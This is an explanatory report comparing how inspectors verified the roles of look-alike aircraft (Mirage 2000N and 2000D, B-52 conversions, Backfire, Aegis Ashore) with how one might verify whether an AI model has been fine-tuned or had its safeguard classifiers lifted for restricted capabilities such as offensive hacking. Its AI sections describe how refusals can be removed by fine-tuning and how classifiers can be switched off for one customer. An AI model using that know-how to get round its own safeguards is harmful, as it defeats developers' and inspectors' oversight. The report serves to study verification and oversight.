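# Verifying the Configured Role of Dual-Capable Aircraft and of AI Models

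## The Mirage 2000N and 2000D, and the terms needed to compare them with AI models

The Mirage 2000N and the Mirage 2000D are two versions of a French two-seat strike aircraft made by Dassault Aviation, and they are hard to tell apart when parked side by side. The N carried a nuclear missile and served in the air-launched part of France's nuclear deterrent from 1988 to 2018. The D is a conventional bomber that Dassault developed from the N, and the French air force still flies it.

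Arms control negotiators have had to deal with look-alike aircraft, mostly American and Soviet bombers. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar problem. Two copies of an AI model can look the same to an outsider even though the developer has set up one for dangerous work, such as breaking into computer systems, and blocked the other from doing it.

### From the N to the D

The French air staff asked for the nuclear aircraft in February 1978, at first as a single-seater. By the summer of 1979 it wanted two seats, a terrain-following radar, and the ability to carry both conventional weapons and the ASMP (*air-sol moyenne portée*, medium-range air-to-surface), a nuclear missile then in development. These dates come from ANFAS's *55 ans Alerte Nucleaire* (2020), a history by the association of France's strategic air forces. Dassault started from the 2000B, its two-seat trainer, and reinforced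 it for fast flight close to the ground. Goebel's *Dassault Mirage 2000 & 4000* mentions strengthened wings, while MILAVIA's *Dassault Mirage 2000*, a page on a military aviation site, mentions a strengthened fuselage. The prototype first flew on 3 February 1983. Dassault built 75, according to *End of the Line for the Nuclear Mirage* (2018), an article in the trade publication Aviation International News (AIN).

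The ASMP was 5.38 metres long and hung from the centreline pylon, the attachment point under the belly. A booster accelerated the missile, and a ramjet then kept it at about Mach 3. It could carry a warhead of 150 or 300 kilotons to a target 100 kilometres away. Because the missile took the place of a belly fuel tank, the N carried two bulbous 2,000-litre tanks under its wings to make up the lost range.

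According to Goebel, the first 31 aircraft, the N-K1 batch, could carry only the ASMP and air-to-air missiles for self-defence. The later N-K2 could also drop conventional bombs, and AIN reports that the air force afterwards gave the K1s this ability too. Since the 1979 request already included conventional weapons, the nuclear-only K1 looks more like an early delivery standard than a decision to separate the nuclear and conventional roles. A further standard, the K3, followed in 2009 with an improved missile, the ASMP-A.

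The 2000N also flew combat operations with conventional weapons. Huberdeau's *French Air Force retires Mirage 2000N* lists operations over the former Yugoslavia in 1994–95, over Libya in 2011, and later in the Middle East and the Sahel. But ANFAS describes conventional attack as the aircraft's secondary mission and puts the nuclear mission at about 60 per cent of the squadrons' activity.

Because the new Rafale fighter was running late, the air force announced in 1986 that it would develop the D, a conventional version of the N for attacks at night and in bad weather, under the working name 2000N Prime. Dassault built the D prototype by modifying an existing one. In *Aircraft Photo of N01*, the caption to a photograph from the 1985 Paris Air Show, Seymour (2024) identifies it as N01, the prototype 2000N, which became D01. The modified aircraft flew on 19 February 1991, and Dassault had delivered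 86 production aircraft by 2001.

The air force held a retirement ceremony for the N on 21 June 2018 and flew the last ones into storage on 30 August. Three stayed airworthy for test work, and the others became a source of spare parts, some of which fit the D. Defense Mirror's *French Air Force Retires Mirage 2000N Fighter Aircraft* (2018) quotes a squadron commander as saying that the airframes would serve fleets such as the 2000C or 2000D, and C4Defence's *Farewell to Mirage 2000N* (2018) mentions half-wings going onto Mirage 2000s still in service. Jennings's *France declares upgraded Mirage 2000D operational* covers a modernisation of the D that began in 2015, and Theatrum Belli's *La rénovation à mi-vie des Mirage 2000D achevée* dates the delivery of the fiftieth and last modernised aircraft to 16 June 2026. The air force plans to fly the modernised aircraft beyond 2030.

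### How far the two aircraft are "exactly the same"

The N and the D have nearly the same outer shape but different equipment, although popular descriptions sometimes call them "exactly the same" aircraft. The French Ministry of Armed Forces' *Dassault Mirage 2000 D*, a technical data sheet, gives a single set of dimensions for all versions of the Mirage 2000 (14.55 metres long, 9.13 metres across the wings). Published descriptions of the equipment differ on some details. For instance, several give the D an improved radar, the Antilope 50, whereas *Mirage 2000 (Dassault-Breguet)*, a Federation of American Scientists reference page last updated in 2000, lists the same Antilope 5 that the N had.

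| | Mirage 2000N | Mirage 2000D | Visible to an outsider? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missile | ASMP, later ASMP-A | None | Only while a missile hangs under the aircraft | Goebel; MILAVIA |
| Laser-guided bombs | From the K2 on, but another aircraft or troops had to point the laser | Yes, with its own laser pod | Only while the pod is on | Goebel; French Ministry of Armed Forces |
| Radar | Antilope 5 | Antilope 5 or an improved version | No, the nose cone covers it | MILAVIA; FAS |
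| Navigation | Twin navigation systems, moving map | Two inertial systems, GPS, digital map | No | MILAVIA; FAS |
| Cockpit | Analogue instruments | Touch screen for managing the mission; a digital dashboard since the modernisation | Only from beside the open cockpit | Goebel; French Ministry of Armed Forces; Jennings |
| Nose | Pitot probe (a thin tube that measures airspeed) | No probe | Yes, at close range | Goebel |

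The missing probe is the best outward sign of a D, but it is a strange one to rely on because it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The air-defence version, the 2000-5, also lacks the probe. A photographer at the airfield fence could see that the probe is missing, but a satellite probably could not. Other outward signs are weaker. The big wing tanks began as a feature of the N, but the ministry's sheet shows the D with 2,000-litre tanks too. Ds delivered or upgraded from 2001 have flare dispensers on either side of the spine, just ahead of the tail fin, but older Ds lacked them, so a missing dispenser does not rule out a D.

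Watching what the aircraft do or where they are based would not establish their role either. Four times a year, the strategic air forces rehearsed a nuclear raid with thirty to forty aircraft in an exercise called Poker, and ANFAS lists Mirage 2000Ds among them. An observer who took every participant for a nuclear bomber would have been wrong about the 2000Ds. According to AIN, the fighter wing waiting for its new 2000Ds in the mid-1990s temporarily flew 2000Ns and used them as conventional bombers over Bosnia. An observer there could have mistaken the 2000Ns for aircraft with no nuclear role.

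### Confirming an absence

An inspector can confirm that an N is able to fire the ASMP from one positive finding, such as a missile on the pylon or a working control panel for it in the rear cockpit. To show that a D cannot fire it, the inspector has to rule out the attachment points, wiring, controls and software, and overlooking a single item could make the conclusion wrong. The tasks differ because the N-K2 could do at least part of the D's work, while the D could not do the N's.

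The sources indicate, with one ambiguous exception, that the Mirage 2000D could not carry nuclear weapons. MILAVIA states that it cannot carry the ASMP. The ministry calls it a conventional assault aircraft and lists weapons for it ranging from practice bombs to the SCALP cruise missile, none of them nuclear. The exception is FAS, which describes the 2000D's laser-guided weapons as coming "beyond the nuclear-weapons capabilities adopted for the Mirage 2000 N". This could mean that the 2000D kept those capabilities, but it seems more likely that the sentence is badly worded, because the other descriptions plainly contradict that reading.

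In *Mirage 2000*, a thread on the Key.Aero aviation forum, torpedo (2001) wrote that the D had never carried the ASMP. The next day another user, Puffadder, replied that he had sat in both cockpits of a D and seen a long red switch marked "ASMP" on the right-hand console of the rear one. When he asked about it, someone told him that the aircraft had come with the wiring for the missile but not the software.

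This comes from an anonymous person recalling a second-hand explanation, and no official document supports it. It is not far-fetched, though, since the D's prototype was a rebuilt N. If it is right, the D was unable to fire the missile partly because it lacked the software, which is about the hardest thing for an inspector to check by looking. Software can also be changed during an aircraft's life. Theatrum Belli notes that the recent modernisation opened up the D's core computer system to new functions, some of which the air force develops itself. Nothing suggests that anyone has used this to give the D a nuclear role, but an inspection that found the software missing would be weak evidence that it would still be missing a year later.

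No treaty seems ever to have required anyone to tell the 2000N from the 2000D. START and New START, the agreements with detailed rules on the nuclear role of bombers, bound the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, but France was not a party to them. France did join the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited the number of combat aircraft but did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional ones. France therefore made the distinction between N and D for its own purposes, and no foreign inspector had the job of confirming it. Examples of actual verification have to come from other aircraft, above all heavy bombers such as the B-52H, some of which the United States converted to conventional use under New START.

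### Capability, configuration, configured role and authorisation

People often say that an aircraft "is nuclear" without specifying which of several things they mean. One Mirage 2000N-K2 is enough of an example to distinguish these meanings.

An aircraft's *capability* is everything it could do, including what it could do after further work in a hangar. The 2000B trainer had the capability to become a nuclear bomber, as Dassault showed by making one from it. *Dual-capable*, the usual military term, is narrower and covers only aircraft able to deliver both nuclear and conventional weapons as they stand. The N-K2 was dual-capable, but the D is not. Neither was the N-K1 when it left the factory, because it could perform only the nuclear mission.

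The *configuration* is the set of pylons, wiring, software and weapons on the aircraft at a given moment. It can change within hours. ANFAS describes an exercise called Banco in which mechanics mounted a real missile with its nuclear warhead under a 2000N, and the aircraft went on alert. Afterwards they removed the missile, and the same aircraft flew a two- or three-hour practice mission that ended with a simulated shot. On other days the mechanics could practise with a dummy missile, using the same procedures as for a live one, so a missile under the aircraft did not prove that a warhead was present.

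The *configured role* is what the aircraft is equipped and authorised to do now, rather than what somebody could make it do. Our N-K2 kept its nuclear role throughout Banco, both with the missile on and with it off, because it still had the equipment, the trained crew and the assignment to the nuclear force. The Ns that flew as plain bombers over Bosnia with the other fighter wing had a conventional role during that time, although they were the same type of aircraft. An arms control inspector usually wants to establish the configured role, but can see only part of the configuration.

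*Authorisation* is permission, which France gave at several levels. Assigning a squadron to the nuclear mission was a standing permission, which is part of the configured role. Permission to fire was separate, and only the president could give it. A special branch of the gendarmerie that answers to the government provided a check between these two permissions. Mechanics could work on the ASMP-A only if their orders matched those the gendarmes had received by a different route. In the air, the navigator unlocked the missile and the pilot fired it. An N on alert with a live warhead was therefore technically ready to fire but still had no permission to do so.

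### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots and coding agents, is a very long calculation. The computer turns the input text into numbers, combines these with a very large set of stored numbers called the *weights*, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. If $x$ is the input and $W$ is all the weights, the output is a fixed function $f(x; W)$, so two copies with the same $W$ give the same probabilities for the same $x$, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Developers start with random weights and run a training program that repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on a vast number of examples. The *platform*, which corresponds to an aircraft's airframe, is this trained base model together with the hardware that runs it.

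*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, where the change $\Delta W$ is often small compared with $W$. A developer can use it to make a model more polite, better at law, or better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Developers also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who holds the weights can use it again to remove those refusals. Some methods leave the original weights file unchanged and store $\Delta W$ in a small separate file, and the computer adds it to $W$ when the model runs. Such a model still counts as altered, because it uses $W + \Delta W$ to produce its answers.

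A *safeguard classifier* is a separate AI system that estimates the risk of what users send to the main model, and often of what the main model sends back. If the risk is above a threshold chosen by the developer, the service blocks the request or passes it to a less capable model. Because this process doesn't involve the main model's weights, a developer can switch the classifier off for one customer and leave it on for everybody else while all of them use the same $W$.

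Developers aim these safeguards mainly at *restricted capability classes*, which are kinds of ability, such as offensive hacking or dangerous biology, that only approved users may use. The border of such a class is blurry because a security team looking for a flaw to repair goes through many of the same steps as an attacker. Similarly, ANFAS calls the Mirage 2000N's nuclear and conventional missions inseparable because they shared some phases and crews' training for either helped with the other.

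A *restricted configuration* is a model set up to provide one of these abilities. The developer can create one by lifting the safeguards around the model without changing its weights, or by fine-tuning the weights. If the story about the red switch in the D's cockpit is true, the switch resembles lifting the safeguards, because the wiring was already there and the barriers were software and permission. Rebuilding N01 into D01 is closer to fine-tuning, because Dassault changed the aircraft itself.

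Comparing two weight files bit by bit would reveal even the smallest fine-tuning, but not its purpose. It would reveal no change if the developer had only lifted a safeguard. This report therefore asks two separate questions about the methods inspectors have used to check the configured role of look-alike aircraft. Could those methods show that someone has deployed an AI model with its safeguards lifted for a restricted capability? Could they show that someone has fine-tuned a model to have such a capability?

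## Differences an inspector can see

Negotiators have usually required the owner of look-alike aircraft to make them distinguishable. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in SALT II, their 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty never formally entered into force, but the US Air Force was still planning its bomber modifications around it three years after the signing. Neither side had a right under the treaty to visit the other's airfields, so each had to rely on national technical means, chiefly satellites. A difference between two aircraft was therefore useful only if it was visible from a great distance.

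### How SALT II counted bombers

SALT II allowed each side a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. Of these, no more than 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads or heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. Every B-52 counted toward the total, but only those equipped for these cruise missiles also counted toward the lower limit, so the Soviet Union needed to know which ones they were.

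The rules for telling them apart are in the treaty and its agreed statements, which the National Academies reprint as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979). They work like this:

1. Bombers count by type. Once a country equips one bomber of a type for long-range cruise missiles, every bomber of that type counts as a cruise missile carrier.
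2. A bomber escapes this if it has "functionally related observable differences" which indicate that it cannot do a carrier's job. The other side must be able to verify them by national technical means.
3. The heavy bombers of 1979 (the American B-52 and B-1, the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev) face an easier test. To count as a non-carrier, one of these needs only "externally observable differences", which need not have anything to do with its function. To stop counting as a heavy bomber altogether, it still needs functional ones.
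4. A converted bomber starts to count as a carrier when it comes out of the workshop.

On the day of signing, the United States declared 1,046 launchers for multi-warhead missiles and 573 heavy bombers, nearly all of them B-52s. Only three of the bombers were equipped for long-range cruise missiles. With those three included, the total was 1,049, well under the limit of 1,320. Counting the whole fleet would have raised it to 1,619 and put the United States over the limit.

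Under this rule, a plain bomber counted as a carrier if nobody could tell the two apart, so the owner had a good reason to make the difference easy to see. A simple ban gives the owner a reason to make the difference hard to see, because the other side has to find the forbidden thing before it can complain.

For new types of aircraft, the negotiators asked for functionally related differences, which the treaty defines as features that indicate whether an aircraft "can perform the mission". The definition suggests why they didn't settle for a stripe painted on each carrier, which would show only what the owner wants an observer to believe. A bomber without a bomb bay cannot drop bombs from one, whatever its owner intends, and adding a bay takes work that the other side has some chance of noticing.

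The Soviet Union, for example, used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers, built on the same airframe as one of its heavy bombers. It agreed to give them functionally related differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The parties were less strict about the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter that shares its basic design with the Tupolev-95 bomber. They agreed that it was a different type in its "current configuration", but did not name any feature an observer could check.

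### What strakelets could prove

In April 1982 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government spending for Congress, wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the bomber programme. One of the costs it questioned in *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982) came directly from the SALT II rule.

The Air Force then planned to equip 105 of its B-52Gs for cruise missiles, but not the other 67. It had chosen *strakelets*, fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage, as the visible sign that a bomber was equipped to carry the missiles. The strakelets also housed enlarged air inlets, which brought more cooling air to the aircraft's systems, including those that supported the cruise missiles.

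The Air Force wanted to put strakelets on all 96 of its B-52Hs too, for $35 million, or about $365,000 per aircraft. GAO doubted that this made sense. Air Force engineers had confirmed that the H did not need the extra cooling. Its larger turbofan engines already made it look different from other B-52s, and the Soviet Union had recognised this during the treaty talks. If the H needed a sign at all, GAO suggested, a cheaper one such as "a special marking" might be enough.

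This small dispute over money involves three kinds of sign. The first is parts that the role needs, such as the electronics that prepare and launch the missiles. These are the strongest evidence, but they sit inside the fuselage, where satellites cannot see them. The second is by-products, such as the enlarged inlet, which lets in air to cool the electronics. The third is labels, such as GAO's special marking, which would have been linked to the role only by the owner's statement.

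A strakelet on a B-52H would also have been a label, even though it would have looked like the one on a G. An observer therefore needs to know why a sign is there, as well as what it looks like, to tell what it proves. Even on the G, the strakelet was not purely a by-product, since the United States had chosen it to be visible.

An owner could cheat by passing off a B-52G that could launch cruise missiles as a plain bomber. If the visible difference is a label, the owner can leave it off. Removing a by-product takes some engineering, because the designers would have to bring in cooling air by a less visible route or accept that the electronics might overheat. The owner cannot do without a part the role needs, but can hide it inside the aircraft, or store it next to the runway and install it in a crisis. SALT II prohibited deliberate concealment from satellites but did not require either side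 to change its existing construction and conversion practices, so work under a roof could continue.

Faking a sign matters when the sign is supposed to prove that an aircraft *lacks* a role. A tanker's owner might fix a dummy panel over a working bomb bay, and from orbit the bay could look much like a permanently sealed one. A functional link helps here only if the observer can check that the feature does what it appears to do; otherwise the panel is no better evidence than a label.

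GAO's suggestion was still reasonable for the B-52H. The Air Force planned to convert all 96 into carriers, so no carrier could be passed off as a non-carrier B-52H, and inspectors could already tell the H from the G by its engines. A painted mark would have been much weaker evidence for the B-52G, because 105 were carriers and 67 were non-carriers of the same design.

The Air Force planned to install one electronics package in all its B-52Gs. It included a second inertial navigation system and a third computer, which the carriers needed to be sure of launching their missiles if something failed. In the same letter, GAO proposed leaving both out of the 67 non-carriers, purely to save $21.6 million. Air Force officials replied that this would require a major software revision and make the fleet harder to support. Under the Air Force's plan, the 67 bombers without strakelets would have had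 much of the same electronics as the carriers. The outward difference would have correctly shown their configured role, but it would have been a poor guide to how quickly that role could change.

### New START's two looks

New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons from 2011, allowed inspectors onto the bases, and its definition of "distinguishable" reflects this. Two items are distinguishable if the other side can tell them apart by the "totality of functional and external differences" it can observe. That side first uses national technical means. If it thinks the result may be inconclusive, it can rely on what its inspectors see. This mattered for bombers because those equipped only for non-nuclear weapons did not count towards the treaty's limits.

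Under the definition, the inspecting country judges the satellite images, so the owner cannot insist that a blurred picture was good enough. The word "totality" also means that no single feature has to be decisive. If the functional differences are hidden inside the aircraft, the owner must add an external one. Inspectors must be able to see it when they visit, but the owner does not have to make it visible from space or park the aircraft where a satellite will pass over. The owner first demonstrates the differences at an exhibition, and a country that is not satisfied can take the matter to a joint commission.

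Under SALT II, a satellite had to find one feature that was both visible and informative. With inspectors, these can be separate features. The external difference can be just a label for telling aircraft apart, like the markers the United States put on converted B-52Hs, because an inspector can climb in and check that the label is accurate. On a Mirage 2000D, the missing pitot probe could serve as the label, and the inspector would look for the missile's attachment points and controls. The definition is less useful for software. If the 2000D really had the wiring for the ASMP and lacked only the program, the decisive difference would not be "visible during inspection activities" in any ordinary sense.

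### The Backfire bomber

SALT II's counting rule works when an aircraft comes in two physically different configurations. The dispute over the Soviet Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called Backfire, was instead about which targets the same aircraft could reach. Every Backfire could attack Western Europe and ships at sea. If it could also reach the United States, Washington had an argument for counting it as a heavy bomber.

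In *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, Croker (1980), a US Air Force colonel on a State Department seminar, followed the dispute from inside the American government. Western observers first saw a prototype on the ground at Kazan in July 1970, and analysts initially estimated its maximum range at 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles (roughly 8,800 to 9,600 kilometres). The first version fell short of that, and a redesigned one did better. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) then estimated a substantially lower range than the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency did. After several years of study, aircraft companies and agencies in three countries concluded that a Backfire could just about cross the United States without refuelling if it flew high and one way, and landed in another country.

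Range is difficult to inspect because it depends on how much fuel and how many weapons the aircraft carries, how high it flies, and whether the crew has to return home. The most telling visible feature was a probe for refuelling in the air. But in 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the Soviet Union had no refuelling fleet, and the United States was reluctant to base its argument on refuelling because its own bombers depended on tankers that it wanted to keep out of the talks. The Pentagon also thought that the Soviet Union could extend the aircraft's range fairly quickly by adding fuel tanks, either outside or in the weapons bay, where they would not be visible once the doors were closed.

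Nearly all American officials accepted that the Backfire had some intercontinental range, and that the Soviet Union was dividing the aircraft between its long-range air force and its navy for missions closer to home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to count it because it *could* reach the United States. The State Department answered that a marginal ability to do so did not mean it was designed to. Officials working on SALT for the Secretary of Defense called it the world's "best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber". In the terms used here, the Joint Chiefs wanted to count aircraft by capability and the State Department by configured role, so better photographs would not have settled their disagreement.

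The negotiators ended up with Soviet promises. In January 1976 Henry Kissinger offered to exempt the 120 Backfires already built if later ones counted, and then offered a temporary ceiling of 275. Moscow accepted neither proposal. On 16 June 1979 Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft the ability to strike American territory, including by refuelling it in flight, and would not build it any faster than before. Carter wanted Brezhnev to confirm that the existing rate was thirty a year. According to Croker, Brezhnev did so after another day of argument.

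In 1977, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and his chief arms negotiator told senators they were confident of detecting Backfires paired with tankers. Vance was much less sure that anybody could verify a ban on upgrading the aircraft's range and payload. After the summit, the White House announced that a significant upgrade would break the Soviet commitments, and Moscow replied that it was not bound by American interpretations.

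The same talks solved a related problem more neatly. In November 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, asked whether a Backfire with conventional cruise missiles would escape the limits. The United States had little hope of confirming that such missiles were conventional. Carter had wanted to keep American conventional cruise missiles out of the restrictions, but he gave this up to close the loophole. When negotiators could find no observable difference between two configurations, they could still count both as the more dangerous one.

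The Backfire shows the limit of this method. Inspectors can use an observable difference to tell apart two configurations of an aircraft, but not two uses of the same configuration. They would have the same problem with an AI model that one approved customer uses to repair software and another uses to break into it.

### Aegis Ashore and the missing software

Aegis Ashore is a land-based version of the missile defence system on American warships. The United States has two European sites, at Deveselu in Romania and Redzikowo in Poland. Each has a radar, mounted on a building like a ship's deckhouse, and a vertical launcher for 24 SM-3 missiles, which intercept ballistic missiles. The launcher belongs to the Mk-41 family, which the Navy also uses at sea to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles at targets on land.

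The difficulty came from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet, later Russian, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty therefore allowed Tomahawks on ships but not on land in Romania. In April 2017 the Russian Foreign Ministry, in a statement quoted by the Arms Control Association, called the launcher similar to the "universal Mk-41" and its deployment "a grave violation". By February 2019, RFE/RL reported, Moscow was demanding that the United States destroy the launchers.

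No one disputed that Aegis Ashore resembles the system on Navy ships. The US Missile Defense Agency's fact sheet *Aegis Ashore* lists the radar, launching system and computer processors among the parts similar to those on the Navy's new destroyers. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, admitted that the system "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser", as the Atlantic Council reported in *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*.

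On 8 December 2017 the State Department set out the American case in a fact sheet, which DefenseMirror covered in *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017). Its legal argument was that Aegis Ashore was not a forbidden launcher because it had never contained, launched or tested a forbidden missile. In *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*, the Federation of American Scientists agrees that a launcher broke the treaty only once it had been used to launch such a missile from the ground. The State Department's technical argument was that the launcher was "not the same" as the one on ships, although it shared some structural components, and that the sites lacked the software, fire control hardware and support equipment for Tomahawks.

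Even if the legal argument was right, it might not reassure Moscow, because it concerned only what the launchers had done so far. The technical argument concerned what they could do. An article in Peace Magazine contends that the mechanical and electronic components are unmodified from those on warships, which would leave software as the main difference. The State Department's list of differences includes missing hardware. If that is right, an inspector who knew what a warship carries could look for the missing parts, whereas the magazine's account would leave very little to look for.

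On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 on San Nicolas Island, California, and it flew more than 500 kilometres to its target. In Willett's *US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF*, a Pentagon spokesperson says that the tested system was not the same as Aegis Ashore, which was "not capable of firing a Tomahawk missile". That may well be true. The test showed that a Mk-41 on land can fire a Tomahawk with the right equipment around it, but not whether the sites in Europe had that equipment. Still, the test can't have helped the American case. The Federation of American Scientists describes the launcher as bolted to a semi-trailer and thinks that combining an existing missile with an existing launcher was not a major engineering achievement.

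The United States has since built two launchers derived from the Mk-41, the Army's Typhon and the containerised Mk-70, both designed to be able to fire Tomahawks (Liang, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, 2025). Russia mentioned both in August 2025, when it dropped its declared moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. These launchers make it harder to argue that a Mk-41 on land is inherently defensive, though they don't show that Aegis Ashore could fire Tomahawks.

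Russia and the United States both proposed visits. In October 2020 Vladimir Putin suggested letting inspectors confirm that Russia had no 9M729 missiles, which Washington considered a violation of the INF Treaty, in Kaliningrad. In exchange, as Liang recounts, he wanted inspections to confirm that the Aegis Ashore launchers were *incapable* of firing offensive missiles. The American offer came in a confidential paper of January 2022. *El País* published the paper and the Pentagon confirmed that it was authentic, according to PISM's *The U.S. and NATO Deliver Written Responses to Russia's Security Demands* (2022). Washington would discuss ways to confirm the *absence of Tomahawks* at the two Aegis Ashore sites in return for similar measures at two missile bases of its choice in Russia. Arms Control Today's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals* (2022) presents this offer alongside the Russian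 demands.

Inspectors can look into 24 launch tubes and find out whether they hold Tomahawks. The finding is reliable for that day, but crews can load missiles later, just as French mechanics could hang an ASMP under a Mirage and take it off again. Confirming that the launchers are incapable of firing a Tomahawk is a different task, which would be more useful and much harder.

In its *Press release on submitting a written reaction to the US response* (2022), dated 17 February, the Russian Foreign Ministry said it could consider the narrower American offer, but only as part of a package that included an end to NATO's expansion. Russia invaded Ukraine a week later, and the United States withdrew from the talks. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about whether inspection could have worked. The Federation of American Scientists had already wondered in 2019 whether any amount of openness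 would have satisfied Putin, who seemed to object mainly to having missile defences in Europe at all. It also pointed out that without some access to the sites, Russia could rely only on an American promise.

If a Russian team had gone to Deveselu to check that the capability was missing, it could have searched for fire control cabinets, cables and support equipment. To check the software, it would have had to read the program, confirm that the site's computers were running only that version, and find a way to know that nobody loaded a different one after the team left. The program also runs a working missile defence, which gives the United States a strong reason not to let Russians study it. None of the published offers discussed any of this.

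So the value of missing software depends a good deal on whether hardware is missing too. Cabinets and cables have to come by truck and take time to install, whereas a program can arrive on a disk. If Aegis Ashore lacks both the hardware and the program, the missing hardware limits how fast anyone could convert it, and inspectors could concentrate on that. If it lacks only the program, an inspection could be out of date within a day.

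Neither of the AI cases has an obvious equivalent of the missing cabinets. Lifting a safeguard may take only a changed setting, and a fine-tuned weights file can be exactly the same size as the original. In both cases the machines in the data centre can stay the same, so an inspector would have to look for differences in the model's behaviour, files or software.

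## Removing a nuclear role from a bomber, and restoring it

Russian inspectors never got to check whether Tomahawk equipment was absent from Deveselu or Redzikowo, but they did examine a B-52H bomber after the United States removed some of its nuclear equipment under New START. They were not convinced that the bomber had lost its nuclear role. This is probably the best-documented dispute over whether a working aircraft has lost one role and kept another.

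### Converting 41 bombers

New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and nuclear-capable bombers, and 800 missile launchers and nuclear-capable bombers, whether deployed or not. A deployed B-52H counted as one toward each limit unless it had been converted to conventional-only use. The United States announced in April 2014 that it would convert 30 operational B-52Hs and 12 in long-term storage before the limits took effect on 5 February 2018.

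Mechanics finished converting the first B-52H at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana in the summer of 2015, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion*, and the aircraft kept all its conventional capabilities. The last was ready by 1 March 2017. The total was 41 because an accident destroyed one bomber in the meantime. *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2024), a study for the Nautilus Institute, counts 46 nuclear-capable and 30 conventional aircraft in the active fleet. Another ten converted aircraft are in storage, and the Air Force could make them airworthy again.

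Almost everything public about the work itself comes from Russia, which described it in a letter to American legislators in December 2018. The *Wall Street Journal* published the letter, and TWZ's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019), an article on a defence news site, quotes the relevant passage. It lists the parts without explaining them, so what follows about their functions is inference, mostly from their names:

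1. Mechanics removed the "nuclear code enabling switch" and an interconnection box. The crew presumably used the switch to enter the code that unlocks the weapons, and the box presumably joined it to the cables leading to them. Without these parts, a crew with a valid code would have no way to pass it on.
2. They mounted an inhibitor plate, which seems to block the place where the switch had been. Anyone who wanted to fit a new switch would have to take the plate off first.
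3. They removed cable connectors, which probably leaves a nuclear weapon with nothing to plug into. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear specialist whom Scappatura and Tanter quote, thinks that converting a bomber is largely a matter of this socket.
4. They capped bundles of wires. A cap covers the loose ends, but the wires stay in the aircraft.

None of this affects the engines, bomb bay or pylons, which the aircraft also needs for its conventional missions. TWZ's *What It Will Take To Make The Entire B-52 Fleet Nuclear-Capable* (2024) cites Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot now at a think tank. He expects that the wiring is still in place and that the Air Force could reinstall the missing parts without much difficulty.

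### The New START fins

Each nuclear-capable B-52H has a flat triangular fin, about 30 centimetres long, on either side of the rear fuselage a few metres ahead of the tail. Converted B-52Hs lack these fins, so the two can be told apart from the outside. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists nicknamed the fins "New START fins", but they are reportedly defunct antennas for old jamming equipment.

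The missing fins label a B-52H as conventional, like the special marking that GAO suggested. An owner could pass off a nuclear B-52H as a conventional one just by unbolting two antennas that no longer work.

Labels can still be useful. Scappatura and Tanter collected photographs of the bombers, many taken by military photographers and aircraft enthusiasts, looked for the fins, and read the shortened serial numbers on the nose and tail. They classified all 76 active aircraft this way, 75 of them with high confidence. Russia had an advantage over them because the United States had told it which serial numbers belonged to converted aircraft, so a fin on the wrong bomber would have stood out.

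A photograph, however, shows only whether the fins are there. Scappatura and Tanter point out that an observer must trust that the changes to the first aircraft ended its nuclear capability, that the other 40 received the same changes, and that missing fins reliably identify the modified aircraft.

### Russia's objection and the American reply

The United States exhibited the first converted bomber to Russian inspectors on 10 September 2015 and had to show the features that distinguished it from a nuclear one, including those in the weapons bay. The inspectors could look and measure, but they had no equipment for testing circuits. Their permitted equipment included measuring tapes, torches, tamper-proof seals, pocket calculators and dosimeters for detecting radiation, and their hosts supplied cameras and GPS receivers.

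Russia made its dissatisfaction public on 5 February 2018, the day the limits took effect. In the letter that December, it said its inspectors had been "unable to verify" that the procedure made a bomber incapable of using nuclear weapons. It argued that all the B-52Hs converted this way should therefore still count.

The case for this position is serious. The treaty required a conversion to make the aircraft *incapable* of employing nuclear arms, in a way the other side could confirm. The inspectors could see a plate where the Americans said a switch had been. They had to take the Americans' word for what the switch did, and they could not rule out that the same signal might reach a weapon by another route. Scappatura and Tanter compare the equipment to "black boxes". The Russians also worried that mechanics could quickly reinstall whatever was missing. They had examined one aircraft at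 the exhibition and could learn little from it about the other 40.

The United States answered that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. While the treaty was in force, Russia could send inspectors to check that the modifications were still in place. The treaty's protocol supports the American position on procedure. It lets a country modify the weapons bays and pylon attachments, modify the launcher assemblies, or use "other procedures" that the country develops itself.

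The point about repeated inspections is stronger than it may look, because inspectors only have to find a switch where there should be a plate to catch a reconversion. As with the two Mirages, it is easier to confirm that something is present than that it is absent.

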